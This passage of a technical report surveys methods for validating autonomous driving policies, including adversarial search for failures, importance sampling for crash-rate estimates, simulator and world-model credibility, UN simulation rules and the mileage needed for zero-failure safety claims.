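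The robustness score guides the optimiser towards runs that come closer to failing, whereas a pass or fail result would give it no guidance until the first crash. A run with a smallest gap of 4 metres scores 3 and one with a smallest gap of 1.3 metres scores 0.3, so the optimiser looks for its next test near the second run. But the score guides the search only towards the kinds of failure it measures. In tests by Li, Sifakis and colleagues, two research policies ignored red lights. Such a policy keeps an excellent distance score as long as nobody is crossing.

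The choice of optimiser depends on how long a run takes and how many numbers x contains. Simulated annealing makes random changes to x and sometimes accepts one that lowers the danger, so that it doesn't get stuck. Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulators. It fits a statistical model to the runs so far to predict the score of every untested x and how uncertain each prediction is. The next run uses an x for which the model predicts danger or is very uncertain. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use a model of this kind for all three tasks. They fit it to predict where the system fails, then use it to find the most likely failure and estimate the total probability of the failing region.

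These methods choose all of x before the run starts. If the surrounding cars can change course ten times a second for 20 seconds, x contains at least 200 numbers per car, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. Reinforcement learning instead trains a network, by trial and error, to pick the next disturbance from the current state of the traffic.

### Adaptive stress testing on a commercial truck

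Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an opponent for the driving system. At each time step the opponent chooses a disturbance a and receives log p(a) as its reward. If the run ends without a collision, it also receives a heavy penalty. The log p(a) terms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence of disturbances, so among sequences that end in a collision, the most probable one earns the highest total reward. In principle, the method therefore finds the most likely failure.

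In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of search to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck, in a project with Torc Robotics. Researchers had previously tried it almost exclusively on simple driving models. In the simulation, a car cuts in ahead of the truck. The search can change only the position that the planner receives for the car, not where the car actually is. The team also tried a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. This version of the search starts with random sequences of position errors, keeps the 30% that bring the truck closest to the car, trains the diffusion model to produce more like them, and repeats.

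| | Random runs | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Evaluation runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the errors (higher is likelier) | no collisions | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision | no collisions | $0.02 | $0.52 |

The planner would have looked faultless from the random runs alone, which took 26 hours. The comparison slightly favors the searches, because each had 1,000 training runs first, and the team had also used about 4,500 runs to tune adaptive stress testing. But even the worst settings tried during tuning produced collisions in 3% of runs.

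Adaptive stress testing did not find the most likely failure, however. The diffusion search found collisions that were far more probable under the assumed errors. The opponent also tended to repeat one pattern. A collision required the planner to place the car too far to the left, yet the opponent first shifted it to the right, which needlessly made the sequence less probable. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) lists this tendency to converge on a single failure as the general drawback of falsification. A developer who fixes the one failure the search keeps finding may leave others unfixed.

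The log-probabilities also depend on Warner and colleagues' debatable assumption that the position error at each time step is a separate random draw, with a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance in the direction of travel. A real sensor that misplaces a car will often misplace it in the same direction for several frames in a row. The model treats these persistent errors as almost impossible, though they may be fairly common on the road.

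This experiment was possible because the truck's planner receives the positions of other vehicles as numbers, which the tester can alter. An end-to-end policy has no such input, so the tester has to change the camera images, the weather or the behaviour of other road users. This enlarges the search space and makes each run slower.

### Tests built from a policy's own mistakes

Newer generators write entire scenes. ChatScene uses a language model to write CARLA scenes from descriptions, much as Chandra Shekar and Arab did. LLM-Attacker uses several language models to select which surrounding vehicles should endanger the car, and LD-Scene combines a language model with a diffusion model. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) object in *SPHINX* that a language model has general knowledge of danger but no knowledge of a particular policy's weaknesses. Two crashes can also get the same score for different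 reasons, such as one policy detecting the other car too late and another detecting it but failing to settle on a direction.

Their system, SPHINX, therefore starts from the policy's own drives. For each video frame it records four things:

- which parts of the image influenced the driving command
- how much of that influence came from irrelevant areas, such as buildings
- how much the command varies when the network runs several times on the same frame
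- how abruptly the command changed from the previous frame

SPHINX selects the stretches of video with the worst values. A model that handles both images and text labels the driving in each as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable and writes a diagnosis. A language model turns the diagnosis into a new scene that should provoke the same mistake. The developers then add the scenes to the training data and retrain the policy.

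In one case, a policy met a car coming the wrong way down its lane. It kept accelerating gently, with almost no steering, and braked fully only in the last frame before the crash. After retraining, it took its foot off the accelerator, so to speak, and braked steadily well before the cars met. Do and colleagues compared SPHINX with two other generators on four research policies. These are the average shares of dangerous scenes that each policy completed without an infraction:

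| Policy | Before retraining | After ChatScene | After LLM-Attacker | After SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22% | 42% | 58% | 86% |
| TransFuser | 31% | 50% | 65% | 88% |
| TCP | 37% | 54% | 70% | 93% |
| RAP-ResNet | 31% | 53% | 68% | 92% |

The gains are large, but the test set combined dangerous scenes from all three generators, so each retrained policy was tested partly on the kind of scenes it had trained on. The figures also can't serve as failure probabilities, because nobody knows how often such scenes occur in traffic. SPHINX is mainly a tool for developers, because it needs the network's internal signals, which an outside tester would have to get from the manufacturer.

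### Why rare failures need so many runs

To estimate how often a policy fails, a tester can draw situations at random from a model of real traffic and count the failures. Suppose the true failure probability is p and the tester makes N independent runs. The estimated probability, which is the number of failures divided by N, has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / N)

Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is close to

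1 / √(Np)

For a relative error of 10%, Np must be 100, so the tester needs

N ≈ 100 / p

The tester has to see about 100 failures, however rare they are. If the policy fails in one run in a million, that takes 100 million runs. At 20 seconds each, one computer would need 63 years.

Importance sampling reduces this number by making dangerous situations more common in the test and then correcting for it. The tester draws each xᵢ from a different distribution, q, called the proposal. If Iᵢ is 1 when run i fails and 0 when it doesn't, the estimate is

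P = (1/N) × Σ Iᵢ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

The weight of a run is the ratio p/q, so if a situation is a thousand times more common in the test than in traffic, a crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

In a simple example, walking speeds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.4 metres per second and a standard deviation of 0.25, and a policy hits only pedestrians who move at 2.4 metres per second or faster. That threshold is four standard deviations above the mean, so the collision probability p is 3.2 in 100,000, and plain random testing needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a 10% error. If the tester instead draws speeds from a normal distribution centred on 2.4, half the runs end in a collision. A collision at exactly 2.4 metres per second has a weight of 0.00034, and faster ones have smaller weights. The weighted average is still 3.2 in 100,000, but the tester needs only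 about 450 runs for the same error.

Suppose the policy has a second fault, and also hits anyone slower than 0.525 metres per second because it treats them as standing still. Such people are 3.5 standard deviations below the mean and make up 23 in 100,000, so the true failure probability is now 26 in 100,000. The proposal centred on fast pedestrians produces one this slow about once in 30 trillion runs. The tester will never see the fault:

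| How the tester draws walking speeds | Runs for a 10% error | Likely estimate |
|---|---|---|
| As in traffic | 378,000 | 26 in 100,000 |
| Centred on fast pedestrians | 450, apparently | 3.2 in 100,000 |
| Half centred on fast, half on slow pedestrians | 680 | 26 in 100,000 |

The estimate in the middle row is eight times too low, yet the error that the tester calculates from the runs stays small. The formula is still unbiased, meaning that its average over endless repetitions would be right, because once in 30 trillion runs a slow pedestrian would turn up with a weight of at least 3.6 billion. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this happens generally in problems of this form, with one failure region on each side and a proposal aimed at only one of them.

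The third row shows the remedy, but the tester can use it only if they know about both faults. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) trains a family of proposals to cover several failure regions at once. Arief and colleagues instead train a classifier to draw a boundary around all the failures and some passing situations, then estimate the probability of everything inside it. This estimate may be too high but should not be too low. Their guarantee requires, roughly, that making a failing situation more extreme never turns it into a pass. The rationality tests by Li, Sifakis and colleagues showed that end-to-end policies don't reliably satisfy that condition.

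### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applies importance sampling to whole stretches of driving with many other cars. It starts with a traffic model fitted to recordings of human drivers. Ten times a second, each simulated car chooses among 33 actions (two lane changes and 31 levels of acceleration or braking), with the probabilities found in the recordings. The method identifies the car best placed to cause a crash, and a neural network sets the probability that this car makes a dangerous move. All other cars drive normally. The weight of a run is the product, over all time steps, of each action's normal probability divided by its altered probability.

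Training this network is difficult because most moments in the data are harmless and obscure the few useful ones. The team deleted the harmless moments and joined up the rest, which is what "dense" in the method's name refers to. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remainder learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress. For estimating crash rates, the team rewarded the network for reducing the estimate's statistical error rather than for causing as many crashes as possible.

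The target was an estimate within 30% of the true value at 90% confidence, for which plain random testing needs about 30/p runs.

| Test | Plain random runs needed | Runs with the trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
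| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the track, a Lincoln MKZ drove alone while a computer inserted virtual traffic into what its software perceived.

The evidence is strongest for the simulated highway, where Feng and colleagues also made 234 million plain runs and the two methods agreed on the crash rate within the precision of the test. The figure of 25 million plain runs for the track is calculated from the crash rate that the new method estimated, because nobody could drive that many. If the method missed a kind of crash, both the estimate and the speed-up are wrong. A variant of the training procedure, in which the network learned from the traffic it was controlling, did underestimate the crash rate.

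None of the tested systems was an end-to-end policy. The simulations used two simple models of an automated car, and the Lincoln ran Autoware, an open-source modular system. The search varied only traffic and road layout, not weather or light.

Later work from the same line of research has focused on Autoware. *TeraSim* (2025) estimated that Autoware crashed once per 240 miles in simulated city traffic, about 2,000 times the human rate. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated one crash per 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Autoware improved less than the drop in the ratio suggests, because the later study also assumed a higher human crash rate (3.0 per million miles rather than 1.86).

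Besides producing a crash rate, the search exposed specific faults in Autoware. In a small roundabout, Autoware planned a new path around a car that edged in, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other, so a scenario list would probably have missed it. Liu and colleagues reported the fault and the developers fixed it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction, with a green light, for a car facing a red one, because its prediction program did not account for traffic lights.

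In both studies, the software received the exact positions of all other road users and did not have to detect them. An end-to-end policy can't be tested this way, because its simulator has to produce realistic camera images for every run. Liu and colleagues leave this to future work. They did test a Tesla with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 in ten track runs with a left-turning dummy car or a dummy child, and it passed all ten. But these were ordinary scenario tests, and ten passes are very weak evidence about rare failures.

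### Empty searches and impossible tests

When a search finds no failures, a larger budget or a different score might still find some. For the truck, 2,000 clean random runs imply a collision probability below about 0.15% at 95% confidence, if the assumed errors are right. A clean result from an optimiser doesn't support such a bound, because the optimiser did not choose its tests at random. Corso and colleagues write that testers deem a system safe after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances, but deciding whether exploration is adequate raises the same coverage problem. Testers can check the search by running it on an older version of the policy with known faults and counting how many it finds.

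A search can also return crashes that give no information about the driving policy, because the easiest way to make a car crash is to have another vehicle swerve into it at the last moment. To avoid these, testers can reward the search for finding likely events, as adaptive stress testing does, or penalise simulated drivers for breaking traffic laws. *Dynasto* (2026) combines reinforcement learning for the other vehicle's behaviour with an evolutionary search over starting positions, and looks for failures that are varied and plausible. SPHINX rejects scenes that are physically impossible or in which no policy could avoid the collision.

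Such filters can remove real hazards along with the absurd ones. By its own description, SPHINX requires other vehicles to respect travel directions, yet wrong-way drivers are one of its five test categories. People sometimes drive the wrong way, and a policy should handle this as well as it can.

Checks of whether a collision was avoidable also need care. Warner and colleagues calculated the braking needed to prevent each collision and called the collision unavoidable if that exceeded the truck's limit of 7 metres per second squared. By this rule, four of the nine collisions from the diffusion search were unavoidable and five were the planner's fault. But the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, and the time to collision had dropped below 1.5 seconds about two seconds earlier. If the truck had braked then, it might have avoided some of the four.

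In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a better check for their separate set of scenario tests. They calculate the braking needed from the moment the hazard begins and drop any case that requires harder braking than any human driver achieved in the recordings.

The traffic model is the weakest point of probability estimates. Every weight contains p(x), so if the model makes careless merging half as common as it really is, the estimated rate of merging crashes will be half the true rate. In the model that Liu and colleagues used for Autoware, each simulated driver occasionally overlooks one of the six nearest vehicles. They adjusted how often this happens until the mix of crashes resembled real statistics, and the simulated humans then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00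 in Michigan's records. The match is reassuring, but it is partly a result of the fitting, and it is little evidence of how people behave around a car that drives differently from a human.

The method also needs to predict which situations will be dangerous for the tested system, and it uses a model of a human driver to do this. If a policy fails where a human would have no trouble, the search doesn't make that situation more common, so the failure turns up only as often as it would in random testing. Autoware's odd stop at the green light was frequent enough to appear anyway, but the search could easily miss a rarer fault of that sort. This matters most for end-to-end policies, since they sometimes fail tests that look easy. A developer could reduce the problem by replacing the human model with one fitted to the policy's earlier failures, but the search would then again concentrate on known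 faults.

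## When a simulator result can be trusted

A simulated crash is useful evidence only if the simulator accurately reproduces whatever the policy was reacting to. A modular planner reacts to a fairly short list of things, mainly the positions and speeds of objects, which engineers can supply as numbers, as Warner and colleagues did for the truck. They also need a decent model of how the truck brakes and how other drivers behave, but they don't have to render the scene.

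An end-to-end policy takes camera pixels as input, so the simulator has to render camera images. A pedestrian behind a van, for example, needs clothing, a shadow and a plausible gait, all seen through a lens like the one on the car. Any error in the image may change how the policy drives. The policy might brake for a flickering edge that no real camera would record, or fail to brake because a pedestrian's leg looks too smooth. Engineers don't know which image features the network uses, so they can't tell in advance which errors are harmless.

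Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, separate two models that a simulator needs. Let s be the state of the traffic at one moment, a the policy's action and o the sensor data:

- The transition model, P(next s | s, a), predicts the next state of the traffic.
- The observation model, P(o | s), predicts what the sensors pick up in that state.

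Ordinary vehicle dynamics are considered good enough for the transition model, which predicts how the scene changes, although they describe the tested car better than the people around it. Engineers testing a modular planner can mostly do without the observation model, which generates the sensor data. Testing an end-to-end policy requires both models, and their errors compound in closed loop. A badly rendered frame changes the steering, so the simulator has to render the next frame from a slightly wrong position.

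### From recordings to generated video

| Method | What it keeps from a real drive | What it invents |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop replay | All the sensor data | Nothing, but the policy's actions have no effect |
| Game engine | Usually nothing, sometimes a road layout | Shapes, surfaces, light and traffic |
| Neural reconstruction | The look and layout of one recorded street | Views from places where the recording car never was |
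| World model | A first image, often also a map and the paths of other road users | All later images |

CARLA draws its images with a game engine, which *RAD-2* (2026) blames for a large gap between such simulators and reality.

Neural reconstruction starts from a recording of a real drive. In its most common form, 3D Gaussian splatting, software represents the street as a few million coloured, semi-transparent blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. It can then render the same street from a slightly different position. NVIDIA's standard tool takes about 75 minutes per scene, and *Instant NuRec* (2026) cuts that to 1.5 seconds with comparable image quality. To check the faster version, NVIDIA ran five policy configurations through the same closed-loop simulator with both kinds of reconstruction. This test compares the two reconstructions only with each other, so it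 can't show how closely either matches the real road.

Reconstruction works best near the path of the recording car. If the policy swerves two metres left to avoid the pedestrian, the simulator has to show a side of the van that no camera recorded. Waymo (2026) reports "visual breakdowns" when the simulated route differs too much from the original. Lin and colleagues discarded generated drives that strayed too far from the recording, and they ended closed-loop test runs when the car strayed too far. The method is therefore weakest in emergency manoeuvres.

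A world model is a network that generates the next stretch of video from the previous images and the car's actions. Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and trained it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control a simulation by changing the car's actions, the road layout or a written description. Wayve's world model, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as its predecessor. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that the model can also turn a scene into a safety-critical variant or show it as another vehicle's cameras would capture it.

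*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how such a test runs. A separate program, AlpaSim, tracks the simulation's state and sends the car's latest planned path to the server that runs the world model. The server draws a sketch with lane lines and a box for each road user, and the world model generates new video from the sketch, a text prompt and its own recent images. The policy responds to the video, AlpaSim moves the car, and the cycle repeats. The other road users' paths come from a recording or another source prepared in advance, so the world model mostly affects how those road users look rather than where they go.

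Two limits of the design matter for the pedestrian test. First, the four-camera version generates 16 images at a time, and the car's behaviour has to stay fixed for the whole batch. At 30 images per second, the rate of the training video, a batch lasts 0.53 seconds, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 5.9 metres and the driving policy cannot react. Second, the model refers directly to only about the last second of its own video, so a pedestrian who spends two seconds behind the van may reappear in a different coat, although the sketch keeps the position right.

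Small errors can also accumulate over a long run. *RAD-2* lists this as a general weakness of generated video. NVIDIA reduced the problem by training the model on its own imperfect output, and reports runs of several minutes without much loss of quality.

Developers combine these methods. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation* describes a toolchain that reconstructs real scenes, uses world models to vary their weather and lighting, and runs the driving policy in the resulting scenes using AlpaSim.

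### How well open-loop scores predict driving

Open-loop replay uses real recordings, so it has no rendering errors. It is also faster than closed-loop testing in CARLA, which takes hours per policy. The traditional open-loop score is the average distance between the path the policy plans and the path the human driver took. Guan and colleagues point out that this score penalises valid alternatives. If the human passed a pedestrian on the left, a policy that plans to stop and wait scores badly even though waiting is safe.

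The score can also be high for policies that receive no information about their surroundings. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best results on a standard set of recordings. When Lin and colleagues tested a similar network without cameras in closed loop, it completed 13.4% of the route on average, while three ordinary camera-based policies completed between 39% and 65%. The network without cameras still had the best collision score in the comparison, presumably because it covered so little road.

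NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, scores a planned path of four seconds against recorded traffic. Its main score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, one collision can reduce the score for a scene to zero.

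Wang and colleagues at Bosch collected published results for methods tested on both an open-loop test and the closed-loop Bench2Drive. They compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on both tests, −1 if the order is reversed and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Open-loop measure | Methods compared | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
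|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human path | 7 | −0.36 |
| NC (collisions) | 8 | 0.45 |
| TTC | 8 | 0.59 |
| DAC | 8 | 0.71 |
| EP (progress) | 8 | 0.83 |
| PDMS (combined score) | 8 | 0.90 |

A greater distance from the human path is worse, so a useful distance measure would have a correlation near −1. The published correlation of −0.36 is weak, and ranking the seven methods by the values printed in the study gives only −0.14.

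The combined score correlates much better with closed-loop driving, but the comparison covers only eight methods. The 95% range for the collision measure runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.9, so the true correlation could be strong or absent. All eight methods also scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, which makes them hard to tell apart on that measure.

SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight, but it came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly. However, they also say that the closed-loop scoring rules count slow driving separately, so the drop probably has another cause.

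*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large difference between open-loop and closed-loop results, even in photorealistic neural simulators, for the now-dominant planners based on diffusion and similar methods. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) is more encouraging. Its test, which falls between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation, produces scores that correlate strongly with closed-loop scores, particularly for learned planners.

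Open-loop scores seem most reliable for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as a single family of networks grew, but this relationship did not hold between different designs. So a developer could use open-loop scores to screen new versions of its own policy, while a regulator comparing two manufacturers would learn much less from them. Guan and colleagues recommend at least one test on real recordings and one reactive closed-loop test.

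In all these comparisons, though, the closed-loop result also came from a simulator. A policy could do well on NAVSIM, Bench2Drive and nuPlan (the simulator used for *Pseudo-Simulation*) and still fail on the road for a reason none of them reproduces.

### Measuring the gap to the road

The most direct check is to drive the same manoeuvre on a track and in the simulator and compare the recordings. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026), a benchmark on a small vehicle, describes an earlier study in which researchers copied a physical route into a simulator. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the simulated and real values of steering angle, sideways acceleration and distance from the planned path. The correlation is 1 when the simulated values rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones. This measure ignores a constant error. If the simulated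 car always stops a metre further from the pedestrian than the real car would, the correlation between the two sets of stopping distances is still 1.

For an end-to-end policy, the comparison between simulation and reality has to include the images. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilt a real urban drive in CARLA and ran a camera-based policy through it, first with the game engine's images and then with images from Gaussian splatting. The Gaussian splatting images brought the policy's behaviour closer to the real run, but the evaluation covered only one urban scenario.

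Testers can isolate the effect of rendering by giving the policy a real frame and a rendered copy of it, then comparing the two outputs. Lin and colleagues ran a similar test on three policies and found that their planned paths were about equally accurate on real and rendered frames. When one of the policies drove in closed loop, its error grew much larger as it planned further ahead. They conclude that the rendering is faithful and that most of the gap comes from small driving errors building up.

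This is decent evidence that reconstruction works along the recorded path. But the comparison used average distances from the human path, and two outputs can be equally far from that path in opposite directions. An average also hides the occasional frame in which the rendering makes a pedestrian disappear. A stricter test would measure the difference between the two outputs for every frame and report the largest differences.

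A simulator may be good enough for choosing between policies if it ranks them correctly. Rank correlation measures this, but it ignores how much the misranked policies differ in real performance. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) adds the mean maximum rank violation, which weights each mistake by that difference. Suppose three policies succeed in 70%, 72% and 95% of real runs. A simulator that swaps the first two and one that swaps the last two both have a rank correlation of 0.5, but their mean maximum rank violations are 1.3 and 15.3 percentage points. The second simulator would lead a developer to pick the policy that succeeds in 72% of real runs over the one that succeeds in 95%.

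A simulator can rank policies correctly and still give the wrong success rates. *DREAM* (2026) tested three robot policies on two tasks, putting a block into a bowl and packing fruit, both in reality and in a reconstructed simulation. The correlations between simulated and real success were 0.98 and 0.99, and the simulator never put two policies in the wrong order. Yet simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real success in all but one case. A team could still use a simulator with errors that large to choose the best policy, but not to show that a car fails less than once in a million encounters.

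Engineers can correct for a constant error if they have some real drives. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, describe how to do this with data from NVIDIA. They take n real drives, measure something such as the smallest distance to another vehicle, and reconstruct the same drives in the simulator. They then run k further drives in simulation only. If F is the real measurement, G the simulated one for the same drives and G′ the simulated one for the additional drives, the estimate is

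Estimate = mean(F) + β × (mean(G′) − mean(G))

where β depends on how strongly F and G are related. Suppose the smallest distance averages 9 metres in the real drives, 8 metres in their simulated copies and 8.5 metres in the additional simulations. With β = 1, the estimate is 9.5 metres. The simulator's habit of coming out a metre short cancels, because it affects both simulated averages.

The variance of the estimate, the square of its standard error, falls by a fraction of

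ρ² × k / (k + n)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated measurements. Luo and colleagues had 138 real drives through intersections and 781 additional simulated ones, all with the same driving policy. The correlation was above 0.9, and the variance of the distance estimate fell by 82.9%. Without the simulator, they would have needed 807 real drives for the same precision.

Some of that correlation is easy to get, because how close a car comes to other vehicles depends heavily on road width and traffic, which the simulator copied from the recording. A strong correlation isn't guaranteed in other cases. In the same paper, the correlation between simulation and reality for a walking robot's speed errors was only 0.07, and 400 additional simulated runs reduced the variance by less than 1%.

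The method also estimates averages, while a safety argument is mostly about rare events. If none of the 138 real drives ended in a crash, engineers can't calculate how well simulated crashes correlate with real ones. Luo and colleagues say that such extremes need separate work. The developer would also need new pairs of real and simulated drives after each retraining.

### The UN credibility assessment

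Regulators have turned simulator credibility into a paper trail. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's economic commission for Europe, covers driver assistance systems. Manufacturers can use simulation as evidence for situations that did not come up in road tests. Annex 5 lists five properties of a credible toolchain, meaning the whole set of simulation tools: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. To show them, the manufacturer should go through these steps:

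1. **Management.** It logs each release of the toolchain, stores any version that produced data for certification, and documents that the people using it have the right training.
2. **Data.** It records where the input data came from and links each result to the version and settings that produced it. If a model involves chance, it should still be possible to repeat a run exactly.
3. **Scope.** It describes what the toolchain is for, its assumptions and known limitations, and why the tolerated difference from the real world is acceptable for the test.
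4. **Criticality.** It rates how much the simulation influences the driving system and how serious the consequences of a wrong result would be. Tools that rate high on both get the full assessment.
5. **Verification.** It checks the toolchain for coding and numerical errors, and varies the inputs to see which ones affect the result most.
6. **Validation.** It compares simulated and real results, for example when the car starts to brake for a dummy pedestrian. It can do this for the sensor model, the vehicle model or the complete toolchain.
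7. **Uncertainty.** It estimates how far errors in the data, the parameters and the assumptions could shift the result, and adds a safety margin.
8. **Documentation.** It collects all of this in a "simulation handbook" and keeps it up to date.

An assessor audits the documents and may test the complete toolchain. If simulated and physical results differ too much, the assessor can ask for new tests and an explanation.

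The procedure is sensible, but most of it is phrased as recommendations ("should", "it is recommended"). Annex 5 sets no minimum correlation, and the manufacturer defines the threshold its own simulator must meet. Annex 5 also advises assessors not to substitute their own judgement of the staff's expertise for the manufacturer's.

World models fit the procedure awkwardly. Engineers can verify a conventional simulator by comparing its output with an exact solution of its equations, but a network that generates video has no equation for how a pedestrian's coat should look. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from step 6, where UNECE asks for enough validation scenarios to give confidence that the toolchain will behave the same way in scenarios outside the validation set. When the simulator is a neural network, establishing that confidence raises the same coverage problem as testing the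 driving system.

The UN's separate text for automated driving systems is set to be firmer. A proposal of 10 June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), adds paragraph 5.2.1.8.1, which requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. For a reconstruction, the document could state how far the car may stray from the recorded path before the images become unreliable, and for a world model like OmniDreams, the half-second batches and one-second memory. This would help an assessor reject results from outside the stated limits, but the document can list only the limitations the manufacturer knows about.

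### When the policy and the simulator learn from the same fleet

A developer usually trains its world model on recordings from the same vehicles that supply the policy's training data. If those vehicles never recorded a person in a wheelchair chasing a dog, the policy has not learned to handle that situation and the world model has not learned to generate it. The simulated tests then look reassuring because they omit the same situations as the policy's training data.

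Sometimes a simulator and a driving policy are linked by more than shared data. Wayve's *GAIA-2* (2025) can take internal signals from a proprietary driving model as part of its input. NVIDIA went further and retrained OmniDreams as a driving policy, which cut the collision rate in one simulated test from 6.9% to 4.2%. This is a promising way to build a policy, but testing that policy inside OmniDreams would mean using two versions of the same network, and both might well make errors on the same scenes.

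Waymo agrees that a model trained only on a company's own driving learns from limited experience, but replies that its simulator has learned from much more. The simulator is built on Genie 3, which first trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, so Waymo can simulate a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant on the road. NVIDIA makes a similar case for OmniDreams, which builds on the general video model Cosmos and adds about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries.

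Wayve argues that some crashes are too rare for any developer to collect many examples by driving. In its announcement of GAIA-2 in Automotive World, Wayve gives a US rate of one crash per 535,000 miles and says 0.064% of those crashes are collisions with trees. That works out to one tree collision in about 836 million miles.

The reply is fairly convincing about appearance, since a network trained on thousands of videos of elephants can probably generate a realistic one. It is weaker for lidar, because ordinary videos contain no lidar data and Waymo later trained the model to produce it for its own sensors. That training presumably included few or no elephants, so the simulated lidar image of an elephant would be an extrapolation that nobody has compared with a real one. Developers also can't learn from broad video training how often an event happens. And someone has to think of a hazard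 before prompting for it, so hazards that nobody has imagined are missing unless a search happens to produce them.

Real footage from outside the fleet avoids part of the problem. Waymo can convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with camera and lidar data, and its examples include drives in Norway and Death Valley. The events in these videos really happened, and neither the policy nor the fleet was there, but the model must still generate the lidar data and everything outside the dashcam's view.

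There is little published evidence that world models predict road results. Waymo's announcement includes clips but no comparison between simulated and real behaviour. James relays Wayve's statement that early studies of GAIA-3 "closely" mirror real-world driving results, but gives no correlation or number of drives. Wayve also reports a fivefold drop in rejected synthetic tests, which suggests that the model produces fewer unusable scenes but not that the accepted ones are accurate. The company is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a UK government-funded project to validate world models for safety evaluation. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use.

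A developer could test this objection by keeping real near-misses and crashes out of the training data for both networks, then checking whether the policy behaves in the simulated versions as it did on the road. NVIDIA has held back 5,000 clips from OmniDreams' training, balanced to include accident scenes, construction zones and snow. Because these clips come from the same collection of recordings as the training data, they can reveal poor rendering of rare events in that collection but not of events missing from it.

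## How many miles a safety claim needs

Traffic on public roads supplies the camera images and situations for a test, so testers don't have to render the images or list the situations in advance. But serious failures are so rare in ordinary driving that a developer has to drive a very long way to learn anything about them. The statistical methods for working out how far use only the mileage and the number of failures.

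### A record without failures

Suppose a car fails λ times per mile on average, where a failure is whatever the tester decides to count, such as a crash or a death. Divide a drive of n miles into m short stretches, each with a failure probability of λn/m. If the stretches are independent, the car gets through all of them without a failure with probability

(1 − λn/m)ᵐ

As the stretches get shorter and m grows, this approaches the Poisson probability of zero events:

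P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

Now suppose the car really has driven n miles without a failure. The 95% confidence bound is the value of λ at which such a clean record would have had a probability of only 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a car drives n miles without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n failures per mile at 95% confidence. After 3 million miles without a failure, a developer can therefore claim at most one failure per million miles. The 95% means that a car with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a record. It is not the probability that the car is safe enough.

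ISO 21448 contains the same formula, as Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, but it doesn't prescribe a confidence level. Its example uses 67%, which requires 1.1 / λ miles instead of 3 / λ.

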